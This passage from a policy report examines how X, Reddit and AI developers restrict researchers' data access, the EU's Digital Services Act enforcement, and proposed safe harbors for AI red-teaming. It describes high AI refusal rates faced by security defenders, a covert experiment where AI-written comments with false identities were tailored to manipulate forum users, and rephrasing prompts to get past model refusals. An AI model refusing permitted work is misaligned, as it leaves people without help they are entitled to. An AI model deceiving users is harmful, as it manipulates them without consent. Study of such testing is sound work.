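X also sued Bright Data and other scrapers that were not its critics, but they had allegedly collected data on an enormous scale or overloaded X's servers. The Center stands out among the defendants because it took little data and was a prominent critic of X. Travis Brown, a software developer in Berlin, sued X for closing his account after he published findings about far-right influence on the platform, according to Silicon UK's *Study*. X also sued the World Federation of Advertisers over an alleged boycott, then dropped those claims in July 2026, according to Law360's *X, Ad Group End Fight Over Alleged Ad Boycott Scheme*.

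Asking whether X offered a replacement is less useful here, since a lawsuit doesn't remove any data. But paying for the API would not fully protect a researcher, because X had sued researchers over their conclusions as well as their methods.

The lawsuit against the Center was therefore very probably retaliatory. The case against Media Matters looks similar, though X had a more substantial objection to that group's method. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can deter other researchers, because defending against one is slow and expensive. The Center won in less than eight months, but the case is still not over more than three years after X sued.

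## Reddit charges for its data

In April 2023, two months after Twitter announced the end of free access, Reddit said it would start charging for its API too. Volunteer moderators run Reddit's forums, called subreddits, and researchers value the site because nearly everything on it is public. Researchers have lost much of their access since the announcement, but nobody has identified a damaging study that prompted the first restrictions. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, gave a commercial reason. According to *Reddit Rehab* (2025), a study of the users affected, his main concern was that AI companies had been training language models on Reddit comments for free.

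### Looking for a damaging study

Some research based on Reddit data was unflattering to the company. Fast Company Middle East mentions studies of conspiracy theories and the paths people take into extremism, but it also describes research that helped Reddit, including work that identified a way to reduce harassment. No leaked document or former employee appears to have linked the 2023 decision to a research finding, and Reddit, unlike TikTok and X, did not complain about researchers' conclusions.

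*The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) argues that platforms reduce outside oversight just as they come to rely more on AI. It compares four platforms and finds that each restricted access at about the time it introduced new AI systems. For Reddit, it puts the gap between the AI features and the API prices at less than two months. However, large platforms launch AI features so often that almost any restriction would come within a few months of one. The money Reddit could make from its data is a simpler explanation.

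### What 24 cents buys

From July 2023, Reddit charged $0.24 per 1,000 API calls. A call is one request from a program, and many calls can each return up to 100 posts. Access was free for programs that logged in through Reddit's authorization system and made fewer than 100 calls a minute, according to TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained*.

Burnat and Davidson estimate that "typical research volumes", which they take to be 50 million calls, would cost about $12,000 a year. That number of calls seems far too high for a typical study. At 100 posts per call, it could return 5 billion posts. It would also fit within the free limit of about 52.6 million calls a year.

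The table shows what smaller collections would have cost. The first two rows use a worked example from *Reddit API Pricing 2026* (Bundzylo, 2026), written for a company that sells social media data. The calculation assumes one API call for each post's comments, though long discussions need more.

| Collection | Calls | Cost at the 2023 rate | Time needed within the free limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 posts from 20 subreddits, gathered daily for a month | 600 | $0.14 | 6 minutes |
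| The same posts with their comments | 50,600 | $12.14 | 8.4 hours |
| 1 million posts with their comments | 1.01 million | $242 | 7 days |
| Burnat and Davidson's "typical" year | 50 million | $12,000 | 347 days |

Most academic projects could therefore have continued for free, or for much less than on Twitter. But *Reddit blackout announcements*, a dataset about the protest against the new prices, states that such work was no longer feasible without outside funding. On these figures, collecting that dataset would probably have fitted within the free limit.

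The charges mattered much more to developers of popular apps for reading Reddit. Christian Selig, who made one called Apollo, estimated that he would owe about $20 million a year, which implies some 83 billion calls. Huffman disputed the estimate, but Apollo closed at the end of June.

### Selling the data to AI companies

Reddit said it could "no longer subsidize commercial entities that require large-scale data use". As it prepared to go public in early 2024, it disclosed data licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million, with terms of two to three years. Google was reportedly paying about $60 million a year. OpenAI signed a deal that May.

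The AI companies paid these sums mainly for permission to use the data, rather than for the calls themselves. At 24 cents per 1,000 calls and 100 items per call, downloading all 6.25 billion posts and comments made on Reddit up to 2019 would have cost about $15,000. In the same month as the OpenAI deal, Reddit published a policy that required a contract for any commercial use, including AI training, but still supported research, according to ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy*.

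### Pushshift loses access

Pushshift was an independent archive that many researchers used instead of Reddit's own API. It continually collected new posts and comments through that API and released copies in monthly files. It also ran its own API for searching them. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) describes a collection of 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments, going back to 2005.

Reddit's API was poor at finding old material. *Exploring usability of Reddit in data science and knowledge processing* (2021) found that over 90% of the papers it examined used either Pushshift or a ready-made dataset. When Social Media Lab later connected its academic software to the official API, even paying users could collect at most 900 posts from a subreddit. A researcher willing to pay Reddit's price of 24 cents per 1,000 calls still could not have bought ten years of a busy forum, because the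 API offered no easy way to retrieve it.

In May 2023 Reddit cut off Pushshift, saying that it had broken the API terms and had not responded to the company's messages. Pushshift also had a privacy problem. Reagle explains in *On TheoryOfReddit* that it kept posts users had deleted and was slow to honor removal requests, and that some people used it to find deleted messages. Someone who deletes a post about an illness has good reason to object to this. But Pushshift was also a free copy of the data Reddit wanted to sell, so Reddit had both a privacy reason and a commercial reason to cut it off.

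Moderators later regained access. According to Pushshift, they must apply to Reddit for approval and can then search the full dataset. Researchers who aren't approved moderators can't use the service, although copies of the old files still circulate. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) used a copy that runs to December 2022. Such files are adequate for studying the pandemic but contain almost nothing from after the release of ChatGPT.

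### The blackout and the exemptions

On 12 June 2023 nearly 9,000 subreddits closed to visitors in protest, and more than 4,000 were still closed that Friday, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). The protesters were mostly worried about the apps and the tools moderators used to remove spam and hateful posts, but some academics also supported the protest. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, agreed that AI companies were exploiting Reddit's data but argued that researchers and students should keep free access.

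Reddit kept the price and exempted several groups. It has since narrowed most of the exemptions:

| Group | Terms in 2023 | Terms in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators' tools | Free | Must move to Reddit's own developer platform or get a written agreement by March 2027 |
| Non-commercial apps | Free under 100 calls a minute | Free for apps already approved, until March 2027 |
| Accessibility apps | Some exempt by agreement | Those with written agreements keep access |
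| Academics | Free under the same limit | Can apply to Reddit for Researchers, free for up to a year |

Academics also face restrictions on what they publish. *PETLP* (2025), a paper on privacy in social media research, quotes rules that bar them from sharing Reddit data or any model trained on it. They must also notify Reddit before publishing. Advance notice is less restrictive than a veto, but a researcher with critical findings would have to alert the company while it still controlled their access.

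Reddit for Researchers began as a trial with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for analyzing data without exposing it. OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* reported that dozens of researchers were taking part, on subjects including political debate and health information, and that the partners planned an outside board to judge applications. By October 2025, however, a speaker at an academic conference had said the program had failed to materialize, according to Snurb's *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (2025). The program may have been too small for most researchers to notice. Burnat and Davidson found that Reddit had approved about 34% of the applications whose outcomes were public, but they caution that these cases were incomplete and not a random sample.

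American researchers could not rely on the law for access to Reddit's data. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Reddit about their access (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She noted that Reddit had a history of supplying data to researchers and journalists, though European access rules did not cover the company.

### The University of Zurich experiment

In April 2025, moderators of r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly experimented on its members. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team posted more than 1,700 undisclosed AI-written comments. The accounts' false identities included a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second AI model guessed the target's age,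 gender, ethnicity and politics from their posting history to tailor the reply.

The draft results suggested that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of ordinary users. The researchers argued that the danger of AI manipulation justified the deception, and said a member of the team had checked each comment before posting it. But r/changemyview banned undisclosed AI comments, and its members had not agreed to take part. The moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission replied that it had investigated and formally warned the lead researcher.

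Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The team then decided not to publish. Huffman said the following month that Reddit would do more to verify that its users were human.

The case mainly embarrassed the researchers, and Reddit would have failed its users by doing nothing. It gives Reddit good grounds to ban covert bots and require ethical review. It also supports some limits on collecting individuals' posting histories, since the team used those histories to tailor its arguments. It is a much weaker reason to stop scholars from reading public posts in bulk, because the deception depended on writing comments. It also can't explain the prices or the loss of Pushshift, since both came two years earlier.

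### Archives, lawsuits and the end of the public API

Reddit also restricted the routes that bypassed its API. In June 2024 it changed the file that tells automated visitors which pages they may read, barring all of them, apparently with an exception for Google (Willison, 2024, *Google is the only search engine that works on Reddit now*). Reddit promised at the time that researchers and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, would keep access. Fourteen months later it began blocking the Archive from saving anything but Reddit's homepage, because AI companies had taken Reddit posts from the saved copies. Researchers lost a way to check what a discussion had looked like before users or moderators changed it.

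Reddit sued the AI developer Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had scraped its site without permission. In October, Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and three other companies over what it called "industrial-scale" scraping, according to PBS News Hour. The second case was still in progress in April 2026, when *Reddit Defends Data-Scraping Claims Against Perplexity* (Perlman, 2026) reported that Reddit accused the companies of bypassing security measures to reach copyrighted material.

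The defendants are businesses, and Reddit has not accused them of publishing anything critical. A victory for Reddit could still affect academics, because a circumvention claim could be brought against a researcher who had never opened an account. X's contract claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, by contrast, depended on terms the Center had accepted. A company would be unlikely to sue a small academic project, but a university's lawyers might not want to take the risk.

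Reddit's latest restrictions are its strictest. Since November 2025 every new program has needed Reddit's approval to use the API. In August 2026 Reddit said it would gradually restrict public access, and on 30 September it set an end date. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit stopped taking new requests on 31 October, will start removing unregistered programs on 12 January 2027, and will close the public API that March. Only partners with written agreements are exempt, and it is unclear whether approved academic projects qualify.

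Studies of Reddit's own AI would be among those affected. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined Reddit Answers, which uses AI to answer questions from users' posts. Its researchers typed their queries into the public website because Reddit offers no research access to the answers, but they collected the underlying posts through the official API. From March, a similar team would need Reddit's permission to collect posts this way.

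### A commercial closure

Reddit's restrictions look commercial rather than retaliatory. They began soon after ChatGPT showed how valuable text could be, and no known embarrassing finding came shortly before them. No evidence from inside the company points to retaliation, and the licensing contracts support the reason Huffman gave. He has remained fairly open about that reason. In October 2026 he told Axios that Reddit's latest changes were meant to improve the site for users, strengthen its advertising business and keep out scrapers. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, found two of those three reasons believable.

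Privacy is a weaker justification, because Reddit sells access to the same public posts. It holds only where Reddit can make its customers remove posts that users have deleted and Pushshift did not remove them. Reddit singled out Pushshift because it was a large archive that gave the data away, not because it had criticized the company. Companies that could pay got better access than academics, regardless of what the academics had published.

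Reddit for Researchers is a poor replacement. It may suit an approved university project that can finish within a year, but it offers nothing to journalists or to scholars who want to follow a community for a decade. Reddit probably didn't intend to punish researchers, but by March they will have less independent access to its data than they had before 2023.

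## The European Union orders platforms to reopen access

Since August 2023, Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to let researchers study them. The duty applies whatever a company's reason for restricting access, so nobody has to prove retaliation. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, fined X in December 2025 partly for breaching this duty. The Commission also has open cases against Meta and TikTok, and Reddit will come under the same duty around the end of 2026.

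Earlier closures helped shape the law. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal affairs site, lawmakers drafted its part on public data after "a series of high-profile platform attacks on researchers" and failures in the platforms' own transparency schemes.

### Public data and internal data

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Researchers have two ways to get data from these services.

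Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must give access "without undue delay" and, where technically possible, in real time. Article 40(4) covers data that only the company can see. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and their project before asking the company for the data.

The European Commission sets out the conditions in two guides, *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025) and *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*.

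| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles the application | The company | A national regulator |
| Usable since | August 2023 | October 2025 |
| Researcher must belong to a research organization | No | Yes |
| Researcher must be free of commercial interests and disclose funding | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher must keep the data secure and show a need for it | Yes | Yes |
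| Permitted purpose | Understanding systemic risks in the EU | The same, or assessing what the company does about those risks |
| Researcher must publish results free of charge | No | Yes |

The Act defines systemic risks broadly. In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) lists illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public security, public health and children. But a linguist studying how slang spreads would probably have no right to the data.

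Reporters might benefit because access to public data doesn't require an affiliation. A freelance journalist or a nonprofit newsroom could in principle qualify, but a for-profit newspaper would find it harder to show that it was free of commercial interests.

### How X handled applications

The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine on a very large platform under the Digital Services Act. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists three breaches: X misled users with its blue checkmarks, ran a defective archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers. The Commission set €40 million of the fine for obstructing researchers, about a thousandth of what Musk had paid for the company.

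Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from a partly redacted copy that a US congressional committee released in January 2026. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) gives the fullest account of the part on researchers. Neither author is a neutral observer. Oliver Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, the group that closed its Instagram project under pressure from Facebook, and LK Seiling coordinates a project on researchers' data access. But the Commission relied on X's internal documents as well as interviews with more than 20 researchers and experts.

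When the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications. Fabbri (2026) reports in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that until November 2023, X offered a commercial API costing up to $5,000 a month and an unpublicized email address through which it never approved a request. X then introduced an application form, but approved nobody until 26 January 2024, five months after the duty began.

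In May 2024, X's acceptance rate was 4.7%. Fabbri gives a rejection rate of 95.8%, which is slightly inconsistent, but both figures mean that X turned down about 19 in 20 applicants. The low rate alone doesn't prove obstruction, since many applicants might not have qualified. But the Commission found that X had rejected some for having an unsuitable purpose when their projects appeared to meet the requirement.

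X told the Commission about only three employees who assessed applications, and they did so part-time. It gave no sign that they were familiar with current research. Applicants sometimes waited more than a month for a reply, while X gave them two weeks to answer its questions. It often asked for more information about one point and then rejected the application over another.

Successful applicants received the equivalent of X's $5,000 plan, with a million posts a month for six months. That was a tenth of what Twitter's academic program had allowed. The Commission ruled that X's quotas were too restrictive but did not find the six-month limit unlawful.

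X's archive of advertisements was another obstacle. Users had to choose one country and one advertiser before they could search, so they could not discover a campaign they didn't already know about. Every report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds to arrive, even if it was empty, because the page always checked for updates 100 times, two seconds apart. The Commission concluded that X had "artificially increased" the wait. A French research institute found that the archive contained only 58% of the ads X had shown to a sample of French users in 2023 and 2024.

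### The Commission's reasoning and X's defence

Article 40 does not mention price, and X had steered rejected applicants toward its paid plans. The Commission decided that charging for public data, particularly without a free alternative for researchers, unlawfully restricts research.

The Commission also ruled that X could not reject applicants only because they had no institutional affiliation. The affiliation requirement applies to internal data, and the Commission noted several places where X had confused the two access routes.

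X had turned away researchers outside the EU, citing data protection. The Commission answered that researchers can live anywhere as long as their research concerns risks in the EU. If X sends data abroad, it must make sure the transfer complies with European privacy law.

X's most substantial defence was about the purpose of the research. Under Article 40(12), researchers must use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X took this to mean that a project had to be "directly and exclusively" about those risks, and had to examine how X's systems work rather than what people do on X.

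Marsh and Seiling illustrate the effect with an American who wants to study information operations against elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X could have refused access because the researcher was in the United States, the project examined users' behavior, or some of the posts had nothing to do with Europe.

The Commission replied that "solely" limits what researchers do with the data, and that they may collect posts from other countries if the comparison helps to explain a European risk. The Act's wording gave some support to X's reading of "solely", but almost none to excluding users' behavior, since it defines systemic risks to include those arising "from the use made of their services". X's reading would also have made it very hard to study any campaign that crosses borders.

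The Commission found that a contractual ban on independently scraping public data was "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". It considered scraping necessary for studying how X recommends posts. Eligible researchers don't have to ask permission first, because waiting for an answer could cause undue delay. But X can detect and block scrapers, and a researcher who starts without permission may have to prove eligibility to get unblocked.

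This gives researchers much more protection than the American ruling in X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which the judge did not decide whether X could enforce its scraping ban. It should also stop X from using its $15,000 damages clause against eligible researchers who study European risks. But it is a regulator's interpretation, and the EU's courts have not yet ruled on it.

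The decision binds only X, but other companies' rules look doubtful if the Commission applies the same reasoning to them. Meta restricts its Content Library to people at academic or nonprofit institutions, and TikTok accepts applications only from certain countries. Marsh and Seiling expect companies to rely less on affiliation and location and to reject more applicants over data security or independence.

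It is still unclear how a researcher can challenge a wrongful rejection. Peers notes that the EU's case law has not settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaching the Act. National courts may offer a way. Fabbri reports that the campaign group Bits of Freedom won a ruling under a different article of the Act that made Meta change its Dutch interface.

### X's action plan

X had 90 working days, until mid-April 2026, to propose how it would fix researchers' access. The Commission accepted its plan on 16 July and summarized it in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised to screen applications better and faster, provide public data free of charge, and change its terms so they no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. The Commission had also told X to let researchers request larger quotas, but the summary does not mention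 this requirement.

A month earlier the Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient. It considered the proposed changes partially adequate, but found X's arrangements for auditing them inadequate. This is a serious weakness, because X could offer a free application form and still reject nearly everyone, and only an audit of its decisions would reveal that. The Commission accepted the plan anyway. It said it had clarified several points that X must take into account, but did not list them in its announcement.

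X has six months from July to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. If it takes the full six months, researchers will get the promised access in mid-January 2027, almost three and a half years after they became entitled to it.

### The court challenge and the charge of censorship

X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Their case is the first challenge to an enforcement action under the Act to reach that court, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). On 24 September 2026 the United States applied to join the case on X's side.

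The United States objects mainly to whom the Commission fined. The Commission addressed its decision to X's European subsidiary, two American parent companies and Musk himself. It applied a presumption from competition law that a company controls any business it owns outright. The Department of Justice argued that the Commission had exceeded its jurisdiction by reaching American companies, and had ignored the general principle that shareholders are not liable for a company's actions.

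If the court agrees, it might release Musk and the parent companies from the fine, but the argument gives much less reason to excuse the European subsidiary from its duty to researchers. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had "a solid case" and was ready to defend it, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

American officials have also criticized the Act as censorship. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee released the decision on 28 January 2026, calling it "the EU’s full secret censorship decision". The committee followed with a 160-page report and a hearing, and claimed that the Commission wanted X's "coveted" internal data.

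Marsh and Seiling reply that the data was already public, and that anyone who paid X $5,000 a month could get the same access. Their answer on researchers' access is convincing, since giving someone a copy of public posts does not require X to remove any. The committee's supporters could make a better argument about the Act's separate duty to reduce systemic risks, because a study of disinformation might lead regulators to press a platform about lawful posts. But that objection is to how regulators might use research, and preventing the research would be a poor way to address it.

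The complaint about secrecy has more merit. The Commission must eventually publish a version of the decision, but had not done so almost eight weeks after the fine. Fabbri, who is not a critic of the Act, argues that the Commission still has to justify keeping so much of its enforcement confidential.

### The cases against Meta and TikTok

On 24 October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). After a preliminary finding, a company can see the evidence and respond. If the Commission then confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

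It appears not to have made a final decision on researchers' access at either company by early December 2026. Its later announcements were about other problems:

| Date | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Repeated recommendation of harmful videos |
| 30 November 2026 | Meta | Reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation |
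| 3 December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements |

The TikTok steps that Isola (2026) describes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* were all preliminary findings. The November step on Meta was a settlement. Meta made binding promises to simplify its reporting and appeals systems within four months, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The October 2025 findings against Meta had also covered researchers' access, which the settlement left out.

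The December step doesn't cover data access either. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) charges Meta only with failing to assess and reduce the risk from scam advertisements.

The Commission is also still investigating whether Meta offers outsiders an effective way to follow public debate and elections in real time. According to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), the Commission told reporters that it did not yet have sufficiently solid promises from Meta. CrowdTangle served this purpose until Meta closed it. More than two years later, the Commission has not decided whether Meta broke the law by leaving outsiders without an adequate replacement.

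An open case may still have some effect. Of Meta's three cuts to the Content Library's follower minimum, one came in the month the Commission opened its proceedings and another in the month after its preliminary findings. The timing suggests that the pressure helped, though Meta was also improving the tool in other ways.

### What Reddit and ChatGPT must open

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated Reddit as a very large platform and ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Reddit had declared 57.2 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The companies' new duties begin four months after the Commission notifies them, which PPC Land puts at the end of December 2026 and Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the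 EU* puts in January 2027.

The designation conflicts with Reddit's plan to close its public API in March 2027. Reddit can still close the API, because Article 40 doesn't require any particular tool, but it will have to give eligible researchers access to its public posts some other way. Under the Commission's reasoning, it also can't charge them or forbid them to scrape.

Reddit would probably have to open Reddit for Researchers, its program for academics, to qualified people without a university post. The program's one-year limit may be lawful, since the Commission accepted six months at X. American scholars could apply if their work helps to explain a risk in Europe. A study of a forum for Ohio residents would probably not qualify, so the European rules only partly make up for what American researchers have lost.

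OpenAI's obligations are harder to determine. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to queries, including by searching the web. But ChatGPT writes its answers for one user at a time, and most conversations are private, unlike Reddit's posts, which are on public pages.

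Article 40(12) might therefore give researchers almost nothing from ChatGPT if "publicly accessible" is read narrowly. A broader reading might include the answers anyone could get by typing in the same question. Verfassungsblog argues against narrow readings in general, because the Act already limits researchers to data that is necessary and proportionate. The Commission's decision on X doesn't settle the question for a chatbot.

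Article 40(4) is probably more useful here. Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* explains that vetted researchers could use it to ask OpenAI for internal data to study a systemic risk or check whether the company's safeguards work. They might learn what real users see in the chat window, which outsiders can't reliably find out by testing the API.

AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites.

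Nobody has established how much the right covers. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the legal scholar Natali Helberger asks whether it might cover training data or model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior, if researchers need them to identify a risk. OpenAI would presumably object that these are trade secrets. Helberger also points out that the EU's AI Act gives researchers no comparable right.

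Either company could challenge its designation in court, but Amazon and the retailer Zalando both lost such cases in the General Court and have appealed. Amazon won a temporary delay to one of its duties, but a higher court overturned the delay.

ChatGPT is the first generative AI service the Commission has designated, and it was still the only one in mid-October, when Peers updated his list. Outside researchers who want to study a rival chatbot still depend on whatever access its developer allows, unless the chatbot is part of a platform or search engine that the Act already covers.

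## AI developers forbid some testing and ban accounts

Social media companies mostly restrict how people collect posts, but AI developers also restrict what people may ask their models. This makes it hard to test whether a model refuses the requests it should. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies could come to obstruct researchers as social media platforms had.

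### What the terms forbid

New usage policies from OpenAI and Anthropic took effect in November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November, prohibits bypassing guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Its examples include jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce something its developer has tried to block.

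The chat apps have their own contracts, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). The table combines them with the usage policies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden without prior authorization |
| Uninvited safety testing | Forbidden | No separate rule |
| Running the chat app with a program | Users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | Forbidden without an API key or explicit permission |
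| Exceptions | Case by case, for "specific partners" | By authorization, plus programs for vetted security and life science users |
| Appeal against a suspension | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a chatbot gives dieting advice that could worsen an eating disorder. She has to ask for the advice, and both companies forbid using their models to promote eating disorders. She could argue that testing isn't promotion, but the company's logs would contain only her requests, not her reason for making them. She also needs to ask hundreds of times to get a reliable rate. She can automate this through the API, but its answers may differ from those in the chat window, where both companies restrict automation. If the model refuses, she will want to rephrase the question to see whether a teenager who worded it differently would get the advice, and that may count as circumventing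 a safeguard.

OpenAI allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", but that permission appears among its rules on training other models and doesn't clearly override the separate ban on unsolicited safety testing. The policy doesn't define unsolicited safety testing, so a researcher can't tell when a benchmark becomes a forbidden test. Switching to a business account wouldn't resolve this uncertainty, because OpenAI's contract for businesses and developers also forbids bypassing "safety mitigations".

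Anthropic's consumer terms have a broader clause, which prohibits conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". An accurate but embarrassing study could fit that description. The word "reasonably" sets some limit, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic has used the clause against a researcher. OpenAI reserves a similar power to suspend anyone whose use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI".

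Other developers have similar rules. Google's general terms of May 2024 banned jailbreaking and adversarial prompting except in the company's own safety and bug-testing programs. In 2025 Musk's xAI had a similar ban, with exceptions for members of its official red team and people with prior permission. Meta's policy for its Llama models has prohibited circumventing safety measures since 2024, but researchers can download Llama and test it on their own computers without an account that Meta could close. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has banned all automated tools.

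Nearly all these developers therefore allow some adversarial testing that they approve in advance. Requiring approval is a defensible way to control a dangerous activity, but it lets a company choose who examines its product.

### How seven developers treated researchers in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies. The table shows six of them as they stood in early 2024.

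| Company | Researcher access program | Safe harbor | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Security and academic model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | No | Little or nothing | Some | No |
| Anthropic | Limited | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes, through downloadable models | Security research only | Little or nothing | No | No |
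| Inflection | No | No | Little or nothing | Some | Yes |
| Midjourney | No | No | Little or nothing | No | Yes |

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. The safe harbors that existed mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. They did not protect a researcher who showed that a model produced hate speech. The seventh company, Cohere, had no formal safe harbor but openly permitted "intentional stress testing", provided that testers reported any prohibited output and used it only to document the result.

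The paper says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. It withholds the details of most cases to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reason to suspend them. The account is also one-sided, because the paper's contributors tested AI models themselves, and one of them, Reid Southen, had lost his own Midjourney accounts. They acknowledge that their impressions leave out people who never started such research for fear of the consequences.

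Even so, they describe effects beyond account suspensions. Some researchers chose milder tests, for example using text because images would have been more offensive. Others shared findings only with close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish. Well-connected researchers seemed to get into OpenAI's access program more easily, while others might never hear back. Much of the testing was on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, and on Llama.

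### The two proposed safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, would protect researchers from lawsuits. A company would treat good-faith testing as authorized under US anti-hacking law and waive any of its own terms that forbade the work. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and stop if they came across other people's private data.

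Under the proposal, the company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question in their security safe harbors, so a researcher who embarrassed either company would have depended on that company's judgment of her motives.

The second promise, a technical safe harbor, would protect accounts. A researcher who can't log in gets little benefit from a promise not to sue. The paper sketches a procedure:

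1. The researcher registers a project in advance, giving names, institutions, API key, timetable and the forbidden subjects the tests will touch.
2. If the company's systems flag the account, staff check it against the registration.
3. If the activity matches the plan and the researcher has followed the disclosure rules, the company should normally leave the account open. If it still has concerns, it can suspend the account and explain itself to the researcher's supervisor.
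4. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and gets a decision within a fixed period such as 30 days.

Alternatively, universities or nonprofit groups could decide who gets a research key. The company could trace each key to the organization that issued it, and that organization would be responsible for any misuse.

Registration would help staff distinguish a planned study from an attack, but it works best for universities. The outlined process would check whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution, which would exclude most freelancers. This is in tension with the legal safe harbor, which protects people based on their conduct, regardless of who they are. The paper also acknowledges that neither promise could protect anyone from criminal prosecution. Generating some kinds of images is a crime even for a tester, and only governments can change the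 law.

### Who has adopted them

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbor in January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any of the seven companies had come to a full legal safe harbor, though they found its scope unclear. The extension is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's current usage policies, which ban unsolicited safety testing and mention no exception for academics.

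No major developer appears to have fully adopted both promises by December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic now both let users appeal, which Anthropic did not do in early 2024. But neither company's usage policy provides for independent review of appeals or promises to leave accounts open during good-faith research. Anthropic does state in its policy that triggering an automatic block "does not by itself indicate a violation". This gives researchers a little protection, since testing usually produces many blocked requests.

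AI developers have instead set up programs for vetted users. OpenAI launched one for security professionals in February 2026 and acknowledged that its automatic detection could affect legitimate work (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In August it released a less restricted model to approved defenders because many of them had faced high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic runs verification programs for security and the life sciences.

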